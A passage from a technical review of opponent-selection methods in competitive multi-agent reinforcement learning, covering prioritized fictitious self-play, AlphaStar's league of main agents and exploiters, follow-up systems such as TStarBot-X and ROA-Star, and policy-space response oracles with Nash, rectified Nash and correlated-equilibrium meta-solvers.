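The second weighting, x(1 − x), favours opponents near the agent's own level. Vinyals and colleagues used it for exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, because playing only the hardest opponents can waste games against players who are much too strong.

Weighting opponents by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's win rate against each one, is a curriculum, a way of ordering practice so that the learner improves faster. It doesn't approximate max-min, because an opponent that always wins gets zero weight, as does one that always loses. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, a learner that plays only Scissors has a 0% win rate against Rock, so it never meets Rock, although a max-min learner would need to meet Rock more than any other opponent.

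Descriptions of PFSP sometimes conflate these two purposes. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PFSP as a remedy for uniform sampling, which wastes time on past versions that are too weak or too strong, and adds that PFSP prioritizes more challenging opponents. The hard weighting makes games against weak opponents less common but games against strong ones more common, and only the x(1 − x) weighting reduces both.

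### Strength and forgetting in AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues compared four rules for choosing opponents in a smaller version of their system, with one map, one of the game's three playable races, no exploiters, and training limited to 10 billion steps. They rated each agent against a fixed set of test agents, using 11,000 full games per rating. To measure forgetting, they took the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

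| Opponents during training | Elo against test agents | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half current version | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent that was rated nearly top but was by far the most forgetful. Its lowest win rate against earlier versions was 46% on average over training, so on average some earlier version was beating the current one. The mixture that AlphaStar used kept the high rating without the forgetting, which is the best argument for it.

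A learner can be strong and still forget, because the two columns involve different opponents. The rating summarizes results against a set of outside agents, so it need not fall when the learner forgets how to beat one version of itself. Self-play also helps the learner improve quickly, because its opponent is always evenly matched.

An agent that only imitated human games scored 936 on the same scale. After 10 billion steps, the learner with uniform sampling was just 207 points above that, so it may have needed more training.

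AlphaStar's internal ratings use a version of Elo in which a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to one, instead of ten to one as in chess, so the same gap means a smaller difference in strength. If the ablation used the same formula, the 376-point gap between self-play and uniform sampling corresponds to a win rate of about 72%, and the 21-point gap between self-play and the mixture to about 51%. With 11,000 games per rating, chance in the test games should matter little, but another training run could easily shift a rating by more than 21 points.

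The comparison between PFSP and uniform sampling is the most relevant to the max-min interpretation. PFSP gained 130 rating points over uniform sampling but only one percentage point on the forgetting measure, even though it is meant to improve the learner's worst results. Perhaps the learner's lowest win rate was usually against a recent version, which is hard to beat because it is nearly as good as the learner. In that case, the measure leaves little room for improvement.

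Vinyals and colleagues also report that PFSP gave a less exploitable solution than uniform sampling and a stronger population of agents. They compared two populations by computing an equilibrium mixture for each and playing the mixtures against each other. This comparison can reveal a weakness only if one of the trained agents already exploits it.

The "current version only" learner also differed somewhat from the unregularized self-play in the rock-paper-scissors examples. AlphaStar's agents started from a network that imitated human players and were penalized for moving away from it. Like DeepNash's penalty, this may have reduced cycling. Human data mattered far more than the opponent rule, since an agent trained without it scored only 149.

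### The same pattern in drone pursuit

In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with two small drones, a pursuer that tries to keep the other in view and an evader that tries to escape. They trained both roles in simulation with plain self-play, uniform sampling and PFSP, giving each role the same number of training samples. Their version of PFSP used p = 1 for 90% of its draws and sampled uniformly for the rest.

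When the researchers tested agents against learned opponents from all three methods, plain self-play again did best on average for both pursuers and evaders. PFSP pursuers kept the target in view more than uniformly trained pursuers against every group of evaders. For evaders, the ranking depended on the pursuer they faced.

Self-play again showed signs of forgetting. After 10,000 updates, the pursuer in one run kept the target in view 73% of the time against an evader frozen at that point. By the end of training, it did so only 54% of the time against the same evader. In a second run, the figure fell from 71% to 43%.

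The comparison used two training runs per method, and the pools were small because each run added only one checkpoint per role at the end of each training round. PFSP therefore had fewer past opponents to choose from than in AlphaStar. Still, the result agrees with AlphaStar's ablation and with Patwa's finding that plain self-play had the advantage in Big 2. In all three cases, the learner had a limited training budget and its test opponents did not adapt to it.

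### Testing PFSP against dedicated opponents

The fighting-game benchmark *FootsiesGym* tests exploitability more directly. Two fighters move back and forth, attack and block, and one wins by landing a special attack. A fighter who always makes the same choice is easy to counter, so good play requires mixing choices unpredictably.

The benchmark's developers trained five agents with each of four methods. Two were versions of PPO that always played against their current policy, one with a fixed bonus for randomness and the other with a bonus that shrank to zero. The third, EMAgnet, added a penalty for moving away from a running average of the learner's own past weights. The fourth was PFSP. The PFSP learner shared its main settings with the PPO learner whose bonus shrank, so comparing those two nearly isolates the effect of the opponent rule.

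The developers then froze all 20 agents and trained three new opponents against each one, as Wang and colleagues had done with KataGo. The PFSP agents were harder to exploit than the EMAgnet agents, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 for wins and p = 0.045 for draws). They were not significantly harder to exploit than either kind of PPO agent. Yet in direct matches, PFSP had a positive average result against all three other methods.

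In this experiment, PFSP improved strength against other agents but did not clearly reduce exploitability. The contrast was sharper for EMAgnet, which beat both kinds of PPO agent in direct matches but was the most consistently exploited method.

This was a mild form of PFSP, however, because it affected only a fifth of the games and chose among at most 16 checkpoints, with an exponent of 1/2. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, a learner using the same exponent without any self-play loses 67% of its games to Paper, which is closer to the uniform result than the result for p = 2 is. Five agents per method are also too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the trained opponents give only a lower bound on exploitability. The developers caution that they tuned all four methods only roughly.

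### Keeping other opponents in the draw

Some systems from late 2026 use x(1 − x) but add a minimum amount of uniform sampling so that no opponent disappears. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) does this in MicroRTS, a much simplified strategy game. The pool held up to eight snapshots of the learner and one fixed outside agent. The system estimated each win rate from the last 32 games and drew 10% of opponents uniformly, which gave every member of a full pool at least a 1.1% chance of playing. When a ninth snapshot arrived, the system usually removed the one that the learner beat most often.

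Two kinds of agent trained with the same rules for choosing opponents, the same scripted opponents and the same amount of practice. One was an ordinary PPO agent. The other learned to carry out strategic commands, such as which type of army to build, and a separate component chose the commands. Against a competition-winning program that neither had faced in training, the ordinary agent won 1 game out of 100 and the command-following agent won 33. Against another unfamiliar opponent, the ordinary agent won 54 and the command-following agent won 97. Each kind had only one training run, but gaps this large suggest that the rule for choosing opponents explains only part of how well an agent plays against opponents it has not trained against.

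A sampling formula also does not show which opponents a learner meets. Ananda Kumar (2026) measured this in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, using a two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens. The pool began with fixed opponents, such as simple programs and previously trained agents, and gained a snapshot of the learner every 10,000 games. The system drew 70% of opponents using x(1 − x) and the other 30% uniformly.

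Although this weighting favors even matches, the learners won between 66% and 82% of their games near the end of training in the five runs with recorded win rates. Few even matches were available because the fixed opponents and old snapshots were mostly weaker than the learner. The learner also always moved first during training, and the first player won 63.4% of the evaluation games.

Snapshots gradually displaced the fixed opponents. In a typical run, the share of games against fixed opponents fell from 91% in the first tenth of training to 31% in the last tenth. In a run that started with only one fixed opponent, it fell from 45% to 3%.

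For one training recipe, Ananda Kumar added a rule that restricted 40% of draws to fixed opponents. Fixed opponents then made up 58% to 60% of all draws at the end. This is the expected share if the other 60% of draws still produce a fixed opponent 31% of the time, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.31 is about 59%.

This one change had a large effect on which opponents the agents could beat. Two language models won 14.8% of their games against agents trained without the rule but 7.3% against agents trained with it. The agents trained with the rule also did better against a random player and a rule-based program. But they were among the weakest against the other trained agents, finishing 16th, 17th and 20th out of 20.

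The language models are the most informative test opponents, because the random player and the rule-based program were also fixed training opponents. Ananda Kumar trained each recipe with only one random seed and did not try other values for the 40% share.

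## Training opponents to find weaknesses: AlphaStar's league

PFSP cannot protect a learner against opponents missing from the pool, and solving the max-min problem exactly would help only a little. When the pool in uneven rock-paper-scissors contains only Rock and Paper, the exact max-min strategy plays Paper 75% of the time and Scissors 25%. This strategy wins 56.25% of its games against each member of the pool, but loses 68.75% of its games to an opponent who always plays Scissors.

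Saving more copies of the learner widens the pool, but only with strategies the learner had a reason to adopt. Suppose the learner plays half its games against itself and half against earlier versions, which it beats 70% of the time, so it wins 60% overall. A trick that beats the current version 90% of the time but earlier versions only 10% would lower that to 50%. Training therefore steers the learner away from the trick, and no copy that uses it enters the pool.

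An agent that played only the current version would win 90% of its games with the trick, so training would steer it toward the trick. Such an agent is called an *exploiter*, because it is trained to find weaknesses in particular opponents and not to be strong in general. The adversary that beat KataGo was an exploiter trained after KataGo was finished, whereas AlphaStar's developers trained exploiters alongside the agents they wanted to improve. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* compares exploiters to practice partners who try to expose a friend's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

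### Twelve learners and their rules

Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents at once for 44 days. Each of StarCraft II's three playable races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all starting from networks trained to imitate human players. The researchers periodically added a frozen copy of each agent to a shared pool, the *league*, which grew to almost 900 players.

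| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | Itself, other main agents and the whole league | Current and past main agents | The whole league |
| **Adds a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
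| **Restarts from the imitation network** | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with 25% probability |

A main agent played 35% of its games in self-play and 50% against opponents chosen by PFSP. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and against old main agents that it could no longer beat. When there were no such opponents, these games became self-play too.

A main exploiter that starts from the imitation network would lose nearly every game against a main agent with weeks of training. In half its games, it therefore played past main agents, with a preference for evenly matched ones. In the other half, it played a current main agent unless its chance of winning was below 20%, in which case it played a past one chosen the same way. Restarting from the imitation network made the next exploiter more likely to find a different weakness instead of refining the last attack.

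Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who later tried to rebuild AlphaStar with fewer computers in *TStarBot-X*, calculated how often the original system copied and restarted its agents. A main agent added a copy of itself to the league about every 12 hours, about 86 in all, and a main exploiter restarted at least once a day. Exploiters therefore made up about 70% of the league.

### What each type approximates

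A main exploiter approximates a best response to a narrow target, the current main agents. The approximation is loose because the exploiter joins the league as soon as it wins 70% of its games, even if more training would produce a stronger attack. It also joins if its time runs out first. In the example with only Rock and Paper in the pool, this would happen even to the best response, Scissors, which wins 68.75% of games against the learner.

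A league exploiter targets a broader set of players. It plays past players under PFSP's hard weighting, as a main agent does in half its games, so it also approximates max-min over the league. Unlike a main agent, it does not play itself, does not serve as a training opponent for main exploiters, and sometimes restarts. Vinyals and colleagues intended it to find strategies that no current player could beat, even if those strategies had weaknesses.

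The main agent approximates a max-min strategy, the one with the best worst-case result, against a growing pool of opponents. When an exploiter that beats the main agent joins the pool, PFSP matches the two often until the main agent learns to win. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, once Scissors joins Rock and Paper in the pool, the exact max-min strategy against the pool is also the equilibrium of the whole game.

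To claim that AlphaStar reached an equilibrium, one would need several conditions that the league did not meet:

- The exploiters would have to find best responses, or responses whose errors shrink to zero, and training would have to continue until none could win more than half its games.
- The main agent would have to solve the max-min problem exactly, but PFSP with a finite exponent only approximates it. The convergence theorem for fictitious play doesn't fill this gap, because it requires responses to a uniform mixture and applies to the average policy.
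- The reward would have to depend only on winning. AlphaStar's agents incurred a penalty for departing from human play, and the main agents sometimes earned extra reward for copying the opening of a human game.

Later researchers disagree about whether the league was meant to find an equilibrium. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, name Nash equilibrium as AlphaStar's goal. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), which also builds on league training, contrasts league training with equilibrium-seeking methods such as DeepNash's. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes the main agent's goal in its own league as beating every agent in the population. This last description is closest to the 2019 AlphaStar paper, which describes PFSP as a smooth approximation of max-min.

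Methods that compute equilibria can also use an exploiter. In Nash-DQN-Exploiter, an algorithm described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main agent estimates the value of each pair of actions and plays the equilibrium strategy for those estimates. The exploiter plays a best response to that strategy, which leads the main agent to practice in situations it still handles badly. The equilibrium calculation still sets the main agent's target.

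### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters in the same reduced setting as their comparison of sampling rules:

| League | Elo of main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

If these ratings use the same formula as those inside AlphaStar's league, the gap between the first and last rows means the stronger agent would win about 67% of games.

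*Relative population performance* is one population's expected result against another when each side secretly picks one of its agents to play a game, and both choose with equilibrium probabilities. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, a population with only Rock and Paper scores 43.75% against one with all three moves, because it cannot counter the larger population's mixture of Paper and Scissors.

Vinyals and colleagues use this measure for exploitability. But it applies to the league as a whole, which includes the exploiters, so adding them could raise the score even if the main agent stayed the same.

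The Elo column is more informative about the main agent, although the test may have favored the full league. The test agents included early league exploiters from the main training run, and the agent in the last row had practiced against opponents like them. Exploiters also need their own computing power. Han and colleagues suspect that replacing the main agent's games against league exploiters with more games against its own past versions would have made little difference, but they did not test this.

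### Evidence from inside and outside the league

The main agents formed a nearly transitive group. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The difference is only partly due to most players being exploiters. If cycles had been equally common in all groups of three, roughly 70,000 would have consisted entirely of main agents.

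Vinyals and colleagues also computed the league's *Nash distribution*, the equilibrium mixture of players when each side can choose anyone in the league. It gave most of its weight to recent players. One player entered the mixture when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it. They take this as evidence that the main agents did little cycling or forgetting. But the evidence covers only opponents the league had already produced, and the cycle that exposed KataGo's weakness included players outside its training.

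To test unfamiliar opponents, they trained 17 agents without exploiters, each following a hand-picked strategy. One was a cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base. As training went on, the main agents beat a growing share of these 17 in more than half of 160 games. (The caption of the relevant chart reverses the winners and losers, but the chart's axis and the paper's text support this reading.)

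Meanwhile, the main exploiters' ratings fell. Vinyals and colleagues see this as another sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The exploiters may also have had too little time to find weaknesses, since each had at most 4 billion steps, about a day, to catch up with an opponent that had trained for weeks.

In the final test, AlphaStar played people on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. It won 61 of 90 games and earned ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, all at the level of Grandmaster, the highest league. The imitation networks had averaged 3,699, above 84% of human players.

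Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play, because its opponents did not know they were facing it and had no chance to study it. Even so, Huang and colleagues found games in the published recordings in which AlphaStar lost easily to uncommon strategies, including cannon rushes. Beating a trained agent that used a strategy did not guarantee that AlphaStar could beat a person who used it.

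### One network or a mixture

The Battle.net version used a single network for each race, the last main agent. In December 2018, an earlier version had played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won both matches 5–0. For those games, DeepMind instead drew agents from the league's Nash distribution without replacement, according to its January 2019 post, *AlphaStar*.

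That league also gave its agents more varied objectives. One agent might have to beat a particular competitor, while another had to beat many competitors and build more of a certain unit. This made the agents more diverse, so a player who had learned to counter one could face a different style in the next game.

Drawing without replacement differs slightly from playing the equilibrium mixture. If a player of uneven rock-paper-scissors uses Rock, Paper and Scissors once each in three games, Paper appears a third of the time instead of the equilibrium's half. An opponent who has seen Rock and Paper also knows that Scissors is next. The professionals had no list of the agents, so the difference probably mattered little.

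MaNa later beat a new agent in an exhibition game. That agent had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map as people do, whereas the earlier agents could observe all visible units at once. The loss therefore does not show whether a mixture is safer than a single agent.

A single network can also randomize, but it may settle on one style. Han and colleagues found in recordings of the Battle.net games that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built the same four unit types in every game against other Zerg players. They caution that this may be the best way to play that match-up, or that the league may not have explored the match-up enough.

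Ananda Kumar notes that researchers usually summarize a self-play population with a single rating and keep only the top-rated checkpoint. AlphaStar's main agents are nearly transitive, so this is a reasonable choice for average strength, though not for the worst case.

### Exploiters that cannot keep up

TStarBot-X shows what can happen when exploiters have too little time. Han and colleagues at Tencent first copied AlphaStar's league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, and trained it only on Zerg-versus-Zerg games on one map. The main agent improved, but within five days nearly all the agents were building the same few units. An earlier version had shown much the same pattern over 20 days.

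The whole project processed training data at about a fiftieth of AlphaStar's speed. If its exploiters had trained for as many steps as AlphaStar's, one attempt would have taken more than ten days. With shorter attempts, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap grew as training continued.

Han and colleagues tried three remedies. Some exploiters started from networks that imitated a particular human strategy, such as attacking early with workers. Others continued from the most successful past exploiter, and a third group continued from one slightly weaker than the main agent. Han and colleagues also dropped the league exploiters. The resulting league used a much wider range of units, and its main agent lost only one game against three human players, two of them ranked Master, the level just below Grandmaster.

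The new exploiters also caused problems. One strong exploiter walled off its base and then attacked with flying units. The main agent began building anti-air defenses whenever it saw a wall, before it had seen any sign of flying units. Some exploiters continued training from earlier ones. When these were copied too often, they filled the league with similar strong attacks and abruptly changed the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning. An exploiter improves worst-case play only if the main agent can counter it without playing worse against other opponents.

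ROA-Star, the system that Huang and colleagues built, addresses the same weakness. Their own copy of AlphaStar's league had exploiters that gradually stopped finding flaws. They suspected that the exploiters were searching too broadly, so they gave most of them a specific opening from a set of 193 strategies taken from human games:

- Half the exploiters practiced openings that the main agent carried out poorly, in order to find neglected strategies.
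- About 30% started from the current main agent and refined an opening that already worked well for it, in order to find mistakes in detailed control.
- The remaining 20% searched freely, as in AlphaStar.

Huang and colleagues also trained the agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for scouting. After ten days, they compared the main agent with the one from their AlphaStar copy, using the same computing resources for both. Each played every agent from the two leagues:

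| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 21.6% | 78.4% |

The copy won 70% of its games overall but almost never beat one particular opponent. In a shorter test among main agents, the copy's lowest win rate was 6%. The new exploiters alone raised it to 21%, the changes to prediction and scouting alone to 19%, and both together to 50%.

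The copy is a weaker benchmark than the original AlphaStar, whose main agents trained for about 20 times as many steps. Most of the opponents in the ten-day comparison were exploiters from one of the two leagues, so ROA-Star's agent had practiced against many of them.

Huang and colleagues then ran the kind of repeated test that the 2019 paper lacked. Three professional players each played 20 games against a version of ROA-Star trained for 50 days. They could watch recordings between games, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the others.

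Huang and colleagues conclude that the players did not find a strategy that could keep beating ROA-Star. But ROA-Star led early in all three series. In the two that ended 10–10, it must have lost more of the later games than it won, so the professionals were learning to play against it. Twenty games are too few to tell whether they would have improved further.

### Exploiters as a test

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained agents for the fighting game Street Fighter II using several methods, including a league modeled on AlphaStar's. To measure how exploitable the agents were, they froze the best one from each method on each side of the screen and trained new opponents against it until those opponents stopped improving.

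| Training method | Elo, left / right side | New opponent's win rate, left / right side |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |

The league's agents had much higher ratings than the others but were about as easy for new exploiters to beat, even though they had trained against exploiters in the league. On this evidence, the league improved general strength far more than performance against worst-case opponents.

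The league was much smaller than AlphaStar's and had no human games to learn from, so the result may not carry over to StarCraft II. But it used about 14 times as many training steps as the simplest method in the table and still showed no clear gain in safety. The researchers, playing by hand, could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and then kicking low at the right moment.

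This kind of test can also track progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that trains with DeepNash's method and without exploiters. Its developers trained new opponents against frozen versions of Solly from different stages of training. In a three-player game, these opponents won less against later versions, with their average gain falling to about a quarter of a unit. This is more direct evidence of growing robustness than the falling ratings of AlphaStar's exploiters, because each opponent trained against a fixed target.

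A league can also train an agent to exploit weak opponents rather than to play safely. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a league of its own past versions and deliberately flawed players. The agent remembers earlier hands, so it can recognize and exploit an opponent's habits. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, such an agent would learn to play Rock instead of the equilibrium mixture against someone who always chose Scissors. Designers can therefore add weak opponents to a league as deliberately as they add exploiters, but training against weak opponents rewards punishing mistakes more than avoiding them.

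## Choosing the target openly: policy-space response oracles

To find out which solution concept AlphaStar's agents approximate, one has to work backward from the league's rules for choosing opponents. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) instead lets a designer start with a solution concept and derive the opponent distribution from it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* as a general method that includes several older ones as special cases.

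PSRO starts with one policy per player, which acts at random, and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which a player's only decision is which policy to use, and let a meta-solver compute a probability for each policy.
3. Draw opponents with those probabilities and train a new policy against them, to get an approximate best response.
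4. Add the new policy to the pool.

Any algorithm that turns the table into a distribution can serve as the meta-solver. The next policy learns to beat this distribution, which *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) calls the *target*.

If the pool holds K finished policies, an opponent distribution is a list of K + 1 weights, with the last one for the policy that is still learning. Lanctot and colleagues show that different lists give familiar methods:

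| Method | Weights |
|---|---|
| Independent learning, with all weight on the current policy | 0, 0, …, 0, 1 |
| Iterated best response, with all weight on the previous policy | 0, 0, …, 1, 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1/K, 1/K, …, 1/K, 0 |
| Double oracle | an equilibrium mixture of the pool, then 0 |

OpenAI Five's rule can also be written as a list of sampling weights, with 0.8 on the latest version and 0.2 spread over older ones. But its weights kept changing while the network trained, as AlphaStar's did. Basic PSRO fixes the weights before training each policy, so the policy has one well-defined objective.

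### Double oracle in three policies

McMahan, Gordon and Blum published double oracle in 2003 for games small enough to compute exact best responses. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, starting from Rock, it runs as follows:

| Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best response in the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper, which wins 75% |
| Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors, which wins 75% |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | nothing wins more than 50% |

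In the last row, no strategy in the game beats the mixture, so the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game and the procedure can stop. In a finite two-player zero-sum game it must eventually stop, because every earlier round adds a strategy not already in the pool. Fictitious play took five rounds to find Scissors in the same game.

Double oracle also finds Hammer, the move that wins 60% of games against each of the others but that a learner with a short memory never chose. Once the pool contains Rock, Paper and Scissors, each of them scores 50% against the equilibrium mixture and Hammer scores 60%, so Hammer is the best response.

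As with fictitious play, the result is the mixture, not the newest policy, which here is Scissors. The method is also not guaranteed to be fast. It needs every strategy in rock-paper-scissors and might in a large game too, though Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria in many games need relatively few.

### What Nash and uniform responses leave out

Lanctot and colleagues object to both of the obvious meta-solvers. Uniform weights don't depend on the results in the table, so training can keep producing the same response, as in fictitious play's run of Papers. A learner trained against the Nash equilibrium never faces policies that have zero weight in it. In the middle row above, the target is pure Paper, so the next learner gets no practice against Rock. An exact calculation can correct this in the next round, but a neural network is left untrained in whole regions of the game.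 With more than two players, or without the zero-sum property, a Nash response may also fit one equilibrium and do badly when the other players use a different one.

Their compromise, *projected replicator dynamics*, raises the probability of policies that do better than average but keeps every policy at or above a minimum. With n policies in the pool, the minimum is γ/n, and γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability in their poker experiments. In a pool of Rock and Paper, Rock gets this minimum, which is 20%. Scissors is still the best response, scoring 60% to Paper's 55%, but the learner now faces Rock in a fifth of its games.

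Lanctot and colleagues introduced *joint-policy correlation* to measure how far agents overfit to their training partners. They ran the same training several times with different random seeds, then compared pairs of agents that had trained together with pairs assembled from different runs. In laser tag, two players move around a grid with a limited view and score by hitting each other with a light beam. The table gives the two players' combined points per game. PSRO here means a parallel version that trains ten levels of policies at once, each against a mixture of the opponent's policies up to that level.

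| Map and method | Trained together | From different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest map, independent learning | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Smallest map, PSRO | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Largest map, independent learning | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Largest map, PSRO | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |

PSRO did slightly worse than independent learning with familiar partners but much better with unfamiliar ones. In a variant where the players only collected apples, independent learners lost only 0.3% with unfamiliar partners, presumably because they had little need to adapt to each other. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the meta-solver, since the independent learners also had no pool of saved policies. Using only the highest-level policy instead of the mixture raised PSRO's loss to 14.7% on the smallest map but lowered it to 11.8% on the largest.

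In Leduc poker, PSRO reduced exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) at first, but NFSP's final exploitability was lower. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP's average network mixes more accurately late in a hand, whereas PSRO picks one policy before the hand begins. PSRO won more against fixed opponents, including a random player. Its policies had been trained to punish the mistakes of other policies, which helps against weak players but does little to make PSRO harder to exploit.

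### Rectified Nash: training on opponents one already beats

Balduzzi and colleagues instead use PSRO to build a pool that covers as much of a game's range of strategies as possible. An equilibrium guarantees a tie, but a player who knows the whole range can also exploit a weak opponent. With Nash responses, the pool stops growing once it can form an equilibrium, because nothing beats the target, even if much of the game remains unexplored.

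Their alternative, *rectified Nash*, takes every policy with positive weight in the pool's equilibrium and trains it against the policies it beats or ties, in proportion to their equilibrium weights. They describe it as encouraging agents to "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses".

This looks like the reverse of AlphaStar's hard weighting, and the disc game, the continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, shows how both can make sense. An agent is a point in a disc, and the result of v = (v₁, v₂) against w = (w₁, w₂) is

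φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This is the product of the two distances from the center and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats opponents less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind, while an agent at the center draws with everyone.

Suppose three agents are equally spaced around a circle, so that each beats the one ahead and loses to the one behind. Against w, an agent improves fastest by moving in the direction (w₂, −w₁), which is w rotated 90° clockwise. An agent at 0° beats the opponent at 120°, so training against that opponent pushes the agent toward 30°, mostly outward. It loses to the opponent at 240°, and training against that one pushes it toward 150°, mostly inward. The triangle therefore grows if all three agents train on opponents they beat, but if they train on opponents they lose to, they spiral into the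 center and end up playing the same way.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that training on weaknesses shrinks the range of strategies. In the disc, however, this shrinking moves agents toward the center, which is the only unexploitable point. An agent's worst possible loss is proportional to its distance from the center, so a max-min learner should move inward. AlphaStar needed one network that was hard to beat, and training against hard opponents serves that aim. Rectified Nash instead builds a set of specialists, each of which may be easy to beat. The set can still be safe as a whole, because drawing one of the three agents at random gives the same expected result as playing the center.

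The method can fail in games with many narrow tricks that each work against only one opponent. The pool then fills with specialists whose skills do not transfer to other opponents.

### Blotto, Lotto and a surprise for self-play

Balduzzi and colleagues tested four opponent rules in two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. In differentiable Lotto, players choose where to place servers to attract nine customers, who mostly go to the nearest one. The researchers gave each rule the same number of training calls and compared the resulting pools by relative population performance, the measure Vinyals and colleagues later used for AlphaStar's league.

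Rectified Nash did best in both games. Uniform and Nash responses were about equal, and self-play was far behind. But this comparison counted only the final agent from self-play, while it counted the whole pool from each of the other methods. When the researchers counted every agent that self-play had produced, it was still last in Lotto, by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it did slightly better than both uniform and Nash responses. Much of its deficit therefore came from discarding earlier agents rather than from its choice of opponents. In Blotto, computing an equilibrium every round for Nash responses brought no advantage over training against the newest agent and keeping every agent.

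As with AlphaStar's league, this measure does not show how exploitable a pool would be in the whole game. Rectified Nash did badly when Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) tested it in Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game, in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*. It kept cycling through the same policies, and exploitability stopped falling. They point out that its designers intended it for symmetric games, and in poker the two players have different roles.

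### When equilibria differ in value

In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium has the same value, and each player can choose one without knowing the other's choice. Solvers differ in which equilibrium they find. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) ran several solvers on small games with many equilibria. DeepNash's method, started from uniform play, reached the most random equilibrium in all 162 randomly generated games where it and CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization, both converged. CFR+ usually reached a less random one. But the choice of equilibrium changed results against flawed opponents by less than 0.02, so it rarely mattered.

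Outside zero-sum games, the choice of target can be very important. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two drivers at a crossing, each of whom can go or wait. In two of the equilibria, one driver goes and the other waits, which favors the driver who goes. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favors them, they crash. In the third equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11, so both wait 83% of the time, and they still crash once in 121 tries on average.

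A traffic light solves this. It picks one driver at random and tells each privately what to do, and neither gains by disobeying. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution σ over combinations of actions such that, for every player, every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σ σ(a, b) [G(a′, b) − G(a, b)] ≤ 0,

where G is that player's payoff and the sum runs over the other players' actions b. In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, players only need to have no reason to opt out before hearing their recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

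Marris and colleagues' version of PSRO computes such a distribution over combinations of policies. For the coarse concept, each player trains one response to the mixture of the other players' policies. For the stricter concept, each player trains a separate response for each policy it might be recommended, against the mixture the others would play given that recommendation.

Many distributions usually qualify, so the designer still has to choose. The designer can maximize the players' total payoff, but several distributions may tie. Marris and colleagues propose the *maximum Gini* solution, which minimizes the sum of the squared probabilities and so spreads weight as evenly as the constraints allow. This solution always exists, is unique, and can be found with a standard quadratic program. In a trading game where both players receive the same payoff, the older meta-solvers got stuck on poor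 outcomes, while the exact coarse correlated solvers reached the highest total payoff.

Convergence does not guarantee that success, because an equilibrium may be bad for everyone. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) makes the same point about learning methods that only minimize regret, the amount a player could have gained by acting differently. It adds total welfare to the training objective.

### Alpha-Rank and its response

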